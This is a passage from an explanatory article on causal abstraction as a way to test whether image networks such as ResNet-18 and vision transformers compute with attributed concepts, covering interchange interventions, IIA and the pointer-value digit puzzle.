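# Causal abstraction in vision models: testing whether image networks compute with the concepts we attribute to them

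## What does it mean for a small causal model to describe an image network?

Causal abstraction is a method for testing claims about what happens inside a neural network. A researcher writes down a short procedure that a person could follow, such as "find the shape of each object, then check whether the shapes match". This procedure is called the high-level model. To test whether the network's internal computation has the same structure, the researcher takes part of the network's internal state from one image, inserts it while the network processes another image, and checks whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts. If the predictions are correct for every pair of images, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network.

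High accuracy on test images doesn't show that a network computes with the concepts we attribute to it. A network that tells cows from camels may be responding to grass and sand, in which case it can score well on typical photographs but misclassify a cow on a beach. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, meaning that it goes with the right answer in the training images but is not what the task is about. Anyone with the weights can trace every multiplication the network performs, but this doesn't show which concepts it uses either. The Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of causal abstraction describes this as something of a paradox, because the complete low-level explanation is available but answers none of the questions people have about robustness or fairness.

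The theory of causal abstraction is older than its use on neural networks. It applies to any system with both a detailed and a coarse description, such as the weather or an economy, and specifies when the coarse description gets the causes right. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern (2019) defined the relevant version, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the coarse model stands for its own cluster of detailed variables. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into an experimental method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* and tested it on language models. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) added a score for partial success and included an image task in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give the fullest formal statement in *Causal Abstraction*.

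### Where an image network holds its information

A convolutional network slides filters, which are small windows of weights, across an image. At each position, a filter computes the weighted sum of the pixels under it. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters and so produces a stack of maps, which the next layer's filters take as input. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, turns a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels into 64 maps of 128 by 128 at its first convolution, according to the layer sizes in *Convolutions and More as Einsum* (2023). Further in, it has 64 maps of 64 by 64, then 128 maps of 32 by 32. The maps keep shrinking while their number grows to 512, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows. At the end, the network averages each map into a single number and computes the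 class scores from those averages.

Feature maps largely preserve position. A cell in the upper left of a map depends mostly on the upper left of the image, so a researcher looking for where the network holds the shape of the upper-left object can start with the cells there. However, ResNets have residual connections, which carry feature maps past the layers in between, as *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) describes. Replacing only what one layer computes therefore leaves the information that bypasses it unchanged.

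*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision transformer that uses no convolutions. The network cuts the image into square patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, which is 768 numbers long in the smallest of the paper's three models, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The sequence also includes a CLS token (short for "class"), a vector that starts with no pixel information. The classifier takes only the CLS token's final state as its input.

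In between, every layer updates all the tokens in two steps. With z for the whole set of vectors, and leaving out a rescaling operation, the steps are:

z′ = z + attention(z)

z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

Attention moves information between tokens by giving each token a weighted mixture of what the others contain. The MLP, a small two-layer network, works on each token separately. Both steps add their output to what the token already contains, so each token holds a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of language models, calls this total the residual stream.

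The same decomposition applies to image networks. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) writes the final CLS vector of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, as its starting value plus one direct contribution from each layer. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) had already measured those contributions and found that most come from late attention layers. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages reduced accuracy by only 1 to 3 per cent. The MLPs could still affect the result indirectly, because later layers take their output as input, and this test does not measure that effect.

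For causal tests, the important difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks is that attention is global. Every convolutional layer is local, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, whereas a vision transformer can combine information from opposite corners of the image in its first attention layer. It could pass an object's colour to the CLS token or to a token over empty background. Nothing in the design keeps that colour in the patches the object covers, so researchers have to test where it ends up.

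### Causal models, interventions and alignments

A causal model has variables, each with a range of possible values, and for each variable a rule that computes its value from the others. The worked example in the 2025 article by Geiger and colleagues is a task about shapes. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, in two pairs. The right output is "true" if both pairs match or if both pairs fail to match, and "false" otherwise. An obvious high-level model has two intermediate variables:

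Y1 = whether shape 1 equals shape 2

Y2 = whether shape 3 equals shape 4

Z = whether Y1 equals Y2

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally determines it, and everything that depends on that variable is then computed from the new value. Suppose the shapes are pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Without an intervention, Y1 is true, Y2 is false and the output Z is false. If someone sets Y1 to false, Z becomes true, even though the first two shapes are still both pentagons. So a causal model specifies both the right answer for each input and what would follow if an intermediate step had come out differently.

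A neural network also fits this definition, with its neurons as the variables and its weights and activation functions as the rules. Asking whether a small model describes a network therefore means comparing two causal models, one with a few variables and one with a great many.

Comparing a causal model with a network requires an alignment, which is a proposed match between the model's variables and parts of the network's internal state. In the basic version, each variable is matched to its own group of neurons, and the remaining neurons are ignored. For the shape task, Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that takes each shape as a pair of numbers rather than a picture. Because they chose the weights, they knew that four neurons in the first hidden layer represent Y1 and the other four represent Y2. In a trained image network, nobody knows the alignment beforehand. The variable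 "shape of the left object" might correspond to the left half of a grid of feature maps, a few patch tokens after the sixth layer, or the CLS token. A concept may also share its neurons with other concepts, so some methods learn a set of directions across many neurons instead.

An alignment must also specify which states of the four neurons count as "true" for Y1. To determine this, we run an input through both models and let the neurons' state stand for the value Y1 has on that input. If two inputs produce the same neural state but different values of Y1, the alignment is wrong, and no further test is necessary.

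### Swapping states between two images

We can set Y2 to "true" directly in the high-level model, but not in the four neurons. An interchange intervention instead copies their activations from another input for which Y2 is true.

The researcher runs the network on a source image and records the state at the aligned place. The researcher then runs the network on the base image, replaces the state at that place with the recorded one, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The researcher makes the same change in the high-level model, giving the variable the value it has on the source and leaving the rest of the base unchanged.

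With the shapes, let the base be pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, for which the output is false. Let the source be square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. On the source, Y2 is true because the last two shapes match. Moving that value into the base gives Y1 true and Y2 true, so the high-level model predicts that the output flips from false to true. If the network's output flips too, the pair counts as a success. (Many studies swap states without a high-level model that predicts the result. That is activation patching, and by itself it shows that a place has an effect, while leaving open what the place stands for.)

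The abstraction condition asks for success everywhere. Write H for the high-level model, N for the network, V for a variable of H and L for the place in N aligned with it. The condition is:

H(b, with V taken from s) = N(b, with L taken from s), for every base image b and every source image s

The network usually outputs a list of class scores, so in practice the comparison uses the class with the highest score. When b and s are the same image, the swap changes nothing, and the condition is simply that the network and the high-level model give the same answer. The condition is stricter for all other pairs. A high-level model with several variables must meet it for each one, and the 2025 article also includes tests that swap two variables at once, each from its own source.

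Nobody can check every pair of photographs. Even the toy task has 81 possible inputs, and so 6,561 ordered pairs for each variable. Researchers therefore sample, and since trained networks rarely pass outright, they report a proportion. In their 2022 paper Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, as the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output equals the high-level model's prediction:

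IIA = pairs with matching outputs ÷ pairs tested

The abstraction condition holds exactly when IIA is 1 over all pairs. Below 1, they argue, a higher IIA gives more reason to use the high-level model in place of the network when reasoning, though how much more is open to dispute. IIA is also an average, so it doesn't show where the failures are. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues had used a different measure, the largest set of inputs within which every swap succeeded. That set at least identifies inputs for which the description always holds.

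### A network with perfect answers that fails the test

The smallest instructive case comes from the 2022 paper. The task is logical AND: the output should be true only if both inputs are true. In the high-level model, V1 is a copy of the first input, V2 is a copy of the second, and the output is V1 AND V2. The network has two hidden units, h1 and h2. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes:

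h1 = 0.45 × (first input) + 0.05 × (second input)

h2 = 0.05 × (first input) + 0.5 × (second input)

output = h1 + h2 − 1

A positive output means true. The published score can be reproduced only if an output of exactly zero counts as false. The alignment matches h1 with V1 and h2 with V2.

| First input, second input | h1 | h2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
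| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four answers are right. But if we use (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, and swap V1, the network and the high-level model disagree. In the high-level model, V1 becomes true and V2 stays true, so the output is true. In the network, h1 takes the value 0.45 from the source and h2 keeps its 0.50 from the base, so the output is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, which counts as false.

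When both inputs are true, the network exceeds the threshold only because each hidden unit receives an extra 0.05 from the other unit's input. The main weights alone, 0.45 and 0.5, add up to 0.95, which is below the threshold. So h1 is not an exact copy of the first input, because it also depends on the second. When the first input is true, h1 is 0.50 if the second is also true and 0.45 if it is not, and the network's correct answer depends on that difference.

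Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and with two variables to swap there are 32 interchange interventions. The high-level model outputs true in eight of them. The network matches it in only two of those eight, where the base and the source are both (true, true) and the swap changes nothing. In the six mismatches, the hidden units sum to 0.95 twice and to exactly 1 four times, which leaves an output of zero. The network also outputs false in all 24 interventions where the high-level model does. That makes 26 matches out of 32, an IIA of 81.25 per cent.

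An IIA of 81.25 per cent is not very good in this case, because the high-level model gives false in 24 of the 32 interventions and a network that always answered "false" would score 75 per cent. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues suggests a more discriminating measure, which includes only pairs for which the swap changes the high-level model's output. The network gets four of the eight such pairs right. The IIA also depends on an arbitrary convention. If an output of exactly zero counted as true, only two interventions would fail and the IIA would rise to 93.75 per cent, with no change to any of the four ordinary answers.

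The swap is a fair test even though it puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself. No input produces h1 = 0.45 together with h2 = 0.50. But the hypothesis that h1 carries the first input and nothing else is a claim about what would happen if h1 changed while h2 stayed the same. Ordinary inputs cannot test that claim, because in this network any change to an input changes both units.

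Geiger and colleagues repaired the network with a single training step on a swapped case, using the high-level model's output as the target. The main weights rose to 0.5012 and 0.5512, the bias moved to −0.9488, and the two output weights rose from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The pair that failed above now gives about 0.13, which counts as true, and the IIA is 100 per cent. The stray weights of 0.05 remain, but they no longer determine whether any output is true or false, which is all the abstraction condition requires. The network gives the same answers as before on the four ordinary inputs, so testing those answers alone could not distinguish the repaired network from the original.

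### Why a probe or a heat map does not answer the same question

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to recover a concept from a network's internal states. If it can recover "red" from layer five, then layer five contains information about redness, but the network may not use that information there. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One of its three hidden units holds x + y, the second holds x + y + z, and the third holds z. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the unit with the full sum affects the output. A probe recovers x + y perfectly from the first unit, and someone might conclude that the network adds x and y first and then adds z. An interchange intervention on that unit doesn't change the output, which refutes that conclusion.

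The same gap appeared in a trained model. Geiger and colleagues further trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes recovered the relation between two noun phrases from nearly every location tested, but interchange interventions showed that this information affected the answer at only a few of them.

Attribution methods, which include heat maps of important pixels, assign each part of the input, or each internal unit, a number for how much it contributed to the output. Unlike probes, these methods can measure causes. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, adds up the effects of small changes along a path from a blank input to the real one. It produces a number for each unit but doesn't show what the unit represents. For example, a heat map that highlights a red triangle doesn't show whether the network responded to the redness or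 the three corners.

Geiger and colleagues give another small example, a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Both equal 7 and feed the output with weight 1, and integrated gradients gives each a score of 7. The units' different roles show up when we replace the value of one unit with the value it takes on a source input of 1, 1, 8 and 8. Replacing the first unit's value gives an output of 2 + 7 = 9, while replacing the second's gives 7 + 16 = 23. The paper presents this as a limit on what one number per unit can express, and explicitly not as a defect of integrated gradients.

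A large network has far more possible alignments than anyone could test by swapping. The Stanford AI Lab account describes using probes and attribution scores to choose which ones to test.

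## How does a concept in an image become a variable one can intervene on?

A sentence is already divided into words when a language model receives it, so a researcher can change its subject by replacing one word with another. A vision network receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, none of which by itself represents "red" or "triangle". To set the variable "colour of the left object" to red, a researcher must first define which arrays of numbers count as pictures with a red object on the left.

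How we draw these groups affects which causal claims are true. Geiger and colleagues use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that crimson caused the peck would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. The group "crimson" is too small, while "coloured" would be too large because it includes blue targets, which the bird ignores.

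### Grouping images by their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, group images by their effect on a behaviour T instead of choosing the groups by hand. T is a yes-or-no response by a person, an animal, a neuron or a machine that sees the image. Two images belong to the same group, called a causal class, if showing one makes T as likely as showing the other. The visual cause of T is then defined as the variable that takes a different value for each causal class. Pixels constitute this variable, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing it, so the only way to change it is to change pixels.

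Their running example illustrates why the word "showing" is essential. It uses black-and-white images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, with a separate coin toss deciding whether each bar appears. A horizontal bar makes T more likely. A vertical bar has no effect on T, but when its coin lands heads, the bar appears and T also becomes more likely by a route that bypasses the image. Someone who only observes, without choosing which images to show, will therefore find that both bars are correlated with T.

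Write h for the state of the hidden causes, which here means the vertical bar's coin. The probability of T for an image i that we merely come across is:

P(T | I = i) = Σ P(T | i, h) × P(h | i), summed over h

The probability of T for an image that we have put there ourselves is:

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ P(T | i, h) × P(h), summed over h

Here "man" stands for manipulation. The formulas differ only in the last factor. If we come across a vertical bar, we can infer that its coin landed heads, but if we draw the bar ourselves, the coin is still heads only half the time.

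Suppose, for illustration, that T has a probability of 0.1 to begin with, a horizontal bar adds 0.5, and heads on the vertical bar's coin adds 0.3.

| Bars in the image | Probability of T when observed | Probability of T when we insert the image |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| vertical only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| horizontal only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The middle column has four different values, so the images fall into four observational classes. The last column has only two, which depend on the horizontal bar, so the horizontal bar is the visual cause. Chalupka and colleagues call the variable that separates observational classes within one causal class the spurious correlate, which here is the vertical bar. A network trained to estimate the probability of T from these images would give better estimates if it used the vertical bar, so the bar would be a shortcut.

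In the table, each causal class consists of whole observational classes. Their main result, the Causal Coarsening Theorem, is that this nearly always happens when a finite set of hidden discrete variables generates the image. Some of these variables may also affect T directly, but T must come after the image and must not appear in it. Among all probability distributions of this form that produce a given observational grouping, almost all produce a causal grouping that merges observational classes without splitting any. The exceptions have measure zero because their parameters must satisfy a non-trivial polynomial equation, whose solutions take up no volume.

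Changing two numbers in our example produces an exception. If the horizontal bar and the coin each add 0.4, then images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar both have an observed probability of 0.5, so they form one observational class. But inserting them gives a probability of 0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Any small change to just one of the 0.4 values makes the observed probabilities differ, which is why such exceptions have measure zero.

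The theorem reduces the number of experiments needed to label a large collection of images. A researcher can sort the images by observed probability, test one image from each class by intervention, and apply the result to the rest of that class. In the bars example, four tests would be enough to label every image. However, the theorem concerns exact probabilities and researchers have only estimates, so it doesn't protect against errors when two classes have nearly equal probabilities. If the true probabilities are 0.49 and 0.51, a researcher with a modest sample will treat the two classes as one, and the single test will then mislabel one of them.

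It also doesn't guarantee that people will recognise the causal classes or find them useful. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), which extends the method to group effects as well as causes, notes that the resulting variables may be barely coarser than the raw measurements. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016) notes that the definitions give no reason to expect such variables to be common.

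### The smallest change with a desired effect

Once we have causal classes, we can ask for the nearest image that would have a different effect. Chalupka and colleagues call the rule that returns this image the manipulator function:

M(i, k) = the image closest to i among all images in causal class k

"Closest" depends on a chosen measure of distance, and they use the Euclidean distance between pixel values. The smallest edit only roughly approximates a proper intervention. By their definition, an intervention on the visual cause must leave the spurious correlate unchanged, and the manipulator function doesn't check this.

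The researchers learn the function in rounds. They first train a neural network to predict the causal class of an image. The algorithm then takes some images, assigns each a new target class, and searches for an image close to the original that the network puts in that class. The researchers show these new images to the real system, record its responses, add the results to the training data and retrain the network.

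In the first experiment, the real system was the bar example, with at most one bar of each kind and a little random noise in the images. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units. In the first round, almost 40 per cent of the edits failed to change the cause of T. After twenty rounds, about 6 per cent failed, and the edits disturbed the irrelevant pixels less. The trained manipulator added and removed horizontal bars and ignored vertical ones. The researchers had built the example, so they could check this against the known cause.

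The second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the behaviour was a person's judgement of which digit an image showed. For each digit, a network learned from 5,000 training images to separate that digit from the other nine. Each network then edited 1,000 of its images to change its own classification of them, for example by turning a nine into a zero. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers looked at each of the 10,000 edited images and typed the digit they saw, or a question mark if they saw none. The majority answer became the image's label for the next round.

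The early edits often changed the network's label for an image without changing the label a person would give it. Over later rounds, the error fell and the edits grew larger, since a person won't read a nine as a zero until whole strokes have changed. Although the networks had learned from human labels, they grouped images differently from people as soon as the images moved away from ordinary handwriting. Chalupka and colleagues connect this with adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, and suggest that their procedure could be seen as training against them.

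### When the behaviour is a network's output

All the definitions still apply if T is "the network outputs cow". The weights are fixed and the output depends only on the pixels, so a hidden coin can influence the output only through the image. The two formulas therefore agree, and every probability is 0 or 1. The visual cause of the output "cow" is whether the image belongs to the set that the network labels "cow".

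We want to know which properties of a scene change the label a network gives its image. For example, would the label change if the cow stayed and the grass became sand? Cows usually stand on grass, so comparing photographs with and without grass largely means comparing photographs with and without cows. Geiger and colleagues show how to state the question exactly, using a benchmark of restaurant reviews. They put the real-world concepts, the input and the network into one causal model, then remove every variable except one concept and the output. The resulting two-variable model describes how, say, the quality of the food affects the predicted rating.

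A model with only a cause and an output leaves out the computation in between. Two networks that give the same output for every image have the same visual causes, even if they work differently inside. The definition by Chalupka and colleagues picks out concepts by their effects but doesn't locate them in the network, so it isn't enough for causal abstraction.

Grouping inputs by their effect on the output can also miss a concept altogether. In the task with two pairs of shapes from the previous section, the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. This puts both cases in the same group, although the intermediate variable "the first pair matches" differs between them. Changing the input and reading the output therefore cannot show whether the network computes that variable.

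The researcher therefore has to define the groupings as part of the high-level model. In Geiger and colleagues' procedure, the researcher stipulates which inputs have which values of the input variables, and the high-level model computes the values of the other variables. The researcher can leave some inputs without a value. In their handmade network for the shape task, only three exact pairs of numbers count as shapes, and every other pair has no value. For image networks, the procedure that generated the images usually determines the input values, so the choice of images is part of the hypothesis.

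### Drawing the images from known attributes

The simplest way to know what an image contains is to have a program draw it from a list of attributes. The labels are then correct by construction, and the program can produce any combination of attributes. *VISION DIFFMASK* (2023), a paper on explaining vision transformers, uses a three-by-three grid of coloured squares. The network counts the red squares with 100 per cent accuracy.

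Even in such a simple world, a correct answer doesn't show which procedure the network used. The same paper points out that the network may use only the red squares, or only the others by subtracting their number from nine. Both high-level models fit every answer, so only an intervention could distinguish them.

The attributes also have to vary independently. In the bars example, a separate fair coin flip determines each bar, so all four combinations occur. If the coins always agreed, a network that used the vertical bar and one that used the horizontal bar would give identical answers on every available picture, and no choice of base and source from those pictures would reveal which bar a network used.

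A drawing program can also produce unintended regularities. If every red object had exactly the same pixel values, a network could compare colours using one pixel from each object. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that judge whether two coloured shapes are the same. It therefore randomly samples each colour's pixel values anew for every image, and also shifts the objects slightly at random.

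Such precautions don't ensure that the groupings carry over to other pictures. Lepori and colleagues tested their networks, without further training, on 1,024 realistic images of pairs of objects on a textured table, made with the 3D program Blender. All five pretrained networks had scored above 95 per cent on the drawn shapes. On the realistic images, the one pretrained with CLIP scored 93.9 per cent and the other four scored between 48 and 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy on the drawn shapes did not reveal this difference. An interchange intervention on drawn shapes has the same limit, because researchers have defined its groupings only for that kind of image.

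### Changing one attribute at a time

A pair of images is easiest to interpret when we know exactly what differs between them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, make pairs for a counting task by deleting one object from an image. If swapping internal states between the two images changes the model's count from one to two, only differences caused by the deletion can explain the change.

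Changing one concept in an image can still change several other properties. Deleting an object lowers the count, but it also removes black pixels. Huang and Chang use small squares and rectangles three times as long, so the amount of black doesn't determine the count across their dataset, because the same amount can come from one rectangle or three squares. Within a single pair of images, however, the count and the amount of black still change together. Chalupka and colleagues had already noted that it can be impossible to change the visual cause without also changing the spurious correlate. Changing only the concept is even harder in photographs, because there is no list of attributes to change and someone has to edit the picture itself.

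Single-attribute pairs have another limit, which is specific to interchange interventions. Suppose the base shows a red square and the source shows a blue square, so they differ only in colour. We swap a part of the network's state that we believe holds colour, and the network responds as if the base square were blue. It would respond the same way if that part held both colour and shape, because the source is also a square. The pair therefore shows that the part holds colour but can't rule out that it also holds shape. To test that, we need a source that also differs in shape, such as a blue triangle. If the network then responds as if the base were a blue square, only the colour has moved. A study that claims separate variables for colour and shape needs both sources that differ from the base in one attribute and sources that differ in both.

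Such swaps can also create combinations that never appeared in training. If every square in the training set was red, a failed swap may mean that the colour is stored elsewhere, or that the later layers can't process a blue square correctly. A training set that includes every combination removes this ambiguity but makes the task easier than most real ones.

### Placing objects inside the patches

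With a vision transformer, the researcher also has to decide where an object lies relative to the grid of patches. If objects are not aligned with the grid, swapping the token for one patch might transfer half an object together with some background. Lepori and colleagues place each object entirely inside one patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or inside exactly four patches when the patches are smaller. An object then enters the network as a known token or group of tokens, as a word does in a language model. They give this as their reason, because the methods they borrow from language-model research assume separate, meaningful inputs. Huang and Chang go further and make every patch either completely black or completely empty.

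The alignment fixes only where the information enters, since attention can carry it elsewhere from the first layer on.

Placing objects inside patches can also make the task easier in a way that changes what a network has to compute. Che, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, trained a small vision transformer to count black disks and varied only their placement. The disks had a radius of 7 pixels and the patches were 16 pixels wide. For each disk k and patch i, they define the share of the disk that falls in the patch:

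ρ(k, i) = area of disk k inside patch i ÷ total area of disk k

A disk at the centre of a patch has a share of 1 in that patch and 0 in all others. A disk centred on the edge between two patches has a share of ½ in each. After each epoch (one pass through the training images), they tested whether a linear classifier could predict the count from the network's output. In the runs they report, the classifier first reached perfect accuracy at epoch 1 for centred disks, epoch 9 for randomly placed disks and epoch 14 for disks on edges.

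All three runs ended at 100 per cent, so placement affected how quickly the network learned, not whether it could. But when every disk sits in its own patch, the number of objects equals the number of occupied patches, and the network can count without working out which pixels belong to the same object. An interchange intervention restricted to such images can't distinguish between these two variables. Che and colleagues warn that total object area can serve as a shortcut in the same way. Adding test images with objects that cross patch boundaries separates the number of objects from the number of occupied patches, and varying object sizes separates it from total area.

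### Labels that match no group in the network

A label can describe an image correctly without corresponding to anything in the network. Suppose the high-level model has a single value "red", while the network responds differently to crimson and scarlet. The high-level model makes the same prediction whether the source image is crimson or scarlet, so if the network's output differs between the two swaps, at least one counts as a failure. Interchange intervention accuracy can therefore be low even when the researcher has found the right part of the network. The high-level model may also make distinctions that the network doesn't. If it has separate values for squares and pentagons but the network treats them alike, no part of the network's state will separate those values.

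We can detect some mismatches without examining the network's internal states. For example, we can replace a crimson object with a scarlet one and see whether the output changes, which applies the criterion of Chalupka and colleagues to the label itself. Part of causal scrubbing, a method Geiger and colleagues describe, applies the same check to internal states by replacing them with states from other images that have the same value of the variable. If the label fits, these replacements should not change the output.

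A network that ignores colour would also pass both checks. The checks can show that a label is too broad, but showing that the network uses the label requires swaps that change it.

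## Does a convolutional network follow a pointer the way the causal model says?

An early test of causal abstraction on images uses a puzzle with four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top left digit is a pointer whose value determines which of the other three digits is the answer. A pointer from 0 to 3 selects the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) introduced the puzzle in *Pointer Value Retrieval* to test whether networks can learn a rule in which one part of the input determines where the answer is. Geiger and colleagues (2022) tested whether ResNet-18 follows this rule internally, and also trained it to do so.

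### The rule and the withheld digits

Each cell of the grid is 40 by 40 pixels and contains one MNIST digit image of 28 by 28 pixels at a random position, so the whole picture is 80 by 80. The high-level model has a variable for each of the four digits: Y_TL for the top left, Y_TR for the top right, Y_BL for the bottom left and Y_BR for the bottom right. It takes their values from the true labels, so it makes no claim about how a network recognises handwriting. The output O is:

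O = Y_TR if Y_TL is 0, 1, 2 or 3

O = Y_BL if Y_TL is 4, 5 or 6

O = Y_BR if Y_TL is 7, 8 or 9

The training images never have a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 in the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 in the bottom right. In the test images, those positions contain only the withheld digits. In both sets the pointer can be any digit, and every digit appears in several positions during training. A network that recognised digits in any position and then followed the pointer would do well on the test images.

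Zhang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG, on the puzzle. When no digits were withheld, both reached 100 per cent accuracy on new images. With digits withheld, both still reached 100 per cent on the training images, but on the test images they did worse than random guessing.

To find out why, the researchers looked at the class scores for test images with a pointer of 0. The network gave very low scores to 1, 2 and 3, which were the only possible right answers. In training, a pointer of 0 had never gone with any of those answers, and the network had learned this regularity. "Follow the pointer" and "follow the pointer, but never answer 1, 2 or 3 when it is 0" give the same answer on every training image. (A 2026 version of the task with three coloured digits concerns the same kind of ambiguity.)

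The failure depends on which examples the researchers withhold from training. In a version with sequences of numbers, the pointer selects several neighbouring digits and the answer is the last digit of their sum. Zhang and colleagues withheld particular combinations of digits, so each digit still appeared in every position during training. The networks that fit the training data answered all the withheld combinations correctly.

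### Matching digits with quadrants

Geiger and colleagues placed their alignment very early in ResNet-18, after the first convolution and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a feature map. For a picture of 80 by 80 pixels, the result is 64 maps of 20 by 20. They divided these maps into four quadrants and matched each quadrant with the digit in that part of the picture, so each digit variable corresponds to 64 × 10 × 10 = 6,400 numbers. The network's residual connections start after this layer, so they can't carry the old digit past a swap.

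Suppose the base image has a pointer of 5, with 8 in the top right, 1 in the bottom left and 3 in the bottom right. The pointer selects the bottom left, so the answer is 1. The source image has a pointer of 2, with 6 in the top right, 9 in the bottom left and 4 in the bottom right. The high-level model predicts the following:

| Quadrant taken from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| top left | 8 |
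| top right | 1 |
| bottom left | 9 |
| bottom right | 1 |

Swapping the top left changes the pointer to 2, which selects the base image's own 8. Swapping the top right or bottom right should have no effect, because the base image's pointer selects neither.

### Training with swaps

The single training step that repaired the AND network was an example of interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues also use here. They move one quadrant at the max-pooling layer from a source image to a base image, and train the network to give the high-level model's answer. With Q_w for the quadrant matched with Y_w, the loss for that quadrant is:

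Loss = Σ CE(H(b, with Y_w taken from s), N(b, with Q_w taken from s)), summed over pairs of training images b and s

CE is the cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the high-level model's answer. The training objective includes this loss for all four quadrants.

The training algorithm works backwards from the output, calculating how each weight should change to reduce the loss. This works as in ordinary training until the calculation reaches the swap. There, the part for the inserted quadrant continues into the source image's run, and the part for the other three quadrants continues into the base image's run. Both runs use the same weights, so the layers below the swap get two updates, one from each image. In this experiment only one convolution lies below the swap, so most of the training affects the layers after it.

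Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every possible pair of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, training uses a sample of pairs and never brings the cross-entropy to zero. The proof therefore gives no guarantee for the test images, so the researchers have to measure IIA on them.

They also use a "typed" version of the training, which treats the four digit variables as the same kind of variable. The internal state for the source's bottom-left quadrant can then be inserted in the top right of the base. A 2 never appears in the top right of a training image but often appears in the bottom left. When its internal state is moved to the top right during training, the later layers receive almost exactly what a withheld image would give them, together with the right answer.

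The paper compares this training with two alternatives. In one, four linear classifiers predict the digits from the four quadrants, and their errors also change the network's weights. In the other, the researchers cut quadrants out of the input pictures, paste them into other pictures at random positions and train on the results.

### The results

All six networks answered at least 99.10 per cent of the training images correctly. The table gives their other scores in per cent.

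| Training method | Accuracy on test images | IIA on training images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| digit prediction | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| intervention training without typing | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| swapping image quadrants | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| typed intervention training | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| typed intervention training with digit prediction | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |

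With standard training, ResNet-18 gives the right answer only for combinations of digits and positions that appeared in its training data, so it doesn't follow the pointer in general.

The network in the row without typing matched the high-level model almost perfectly on the training images but failed on nearly every test image. Training it to have the right causal structure therefore didn't help until the training also moved digits between quadrants. The two methods that did this, one inside the network and one in the images, both scored above 90 per cent.

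The 93.93 per cent score comes from new test pictures, but the later layers had already trained on very similar internal states. If typed training picks both quadrants at random, about one swap in twelve puts a withheld digit where the pointer selects it. The high score therefore shows that a researcher can use a causal model to create useful training cases, but not that a network can work out the general rule from the original images.

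Typed intervention training beat swapping image quadrants by 3 points. The paper reports one figure per method on this task and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. Adding digit prediction to the typed training gained another 2 points. Digit prediction alone didn't improve test accuracy so, as with probes, making the digits easy to read from the network didn't make it use them correctly.

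The same paper shows that the method doesn't always produce general solutions. In a navigation task, a network had to produce a series of moves from a written command and a small grid world. Intervention training raised the share of fully correct answers from 41.67 to 65.65 per cent for commands about objects of a new size. When the target lay in a direction that never occurred in training, the share rose only from 0 to 0.26 per cent, or to 14.72 per cent with extra prediction losses.

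### The score of a swap that changes nothing

The IIA of 88.80 per cent needs to be compared with a baseline, because many swaps shouldn't change the answer. In the worked example, two of the four swaps shouldn't. The baseline is the score of a network that always answers correctly and is unaffected by the swaps. Geiger and colleagues don't report it, so we calculated the figures below from the rules of the puzzle.

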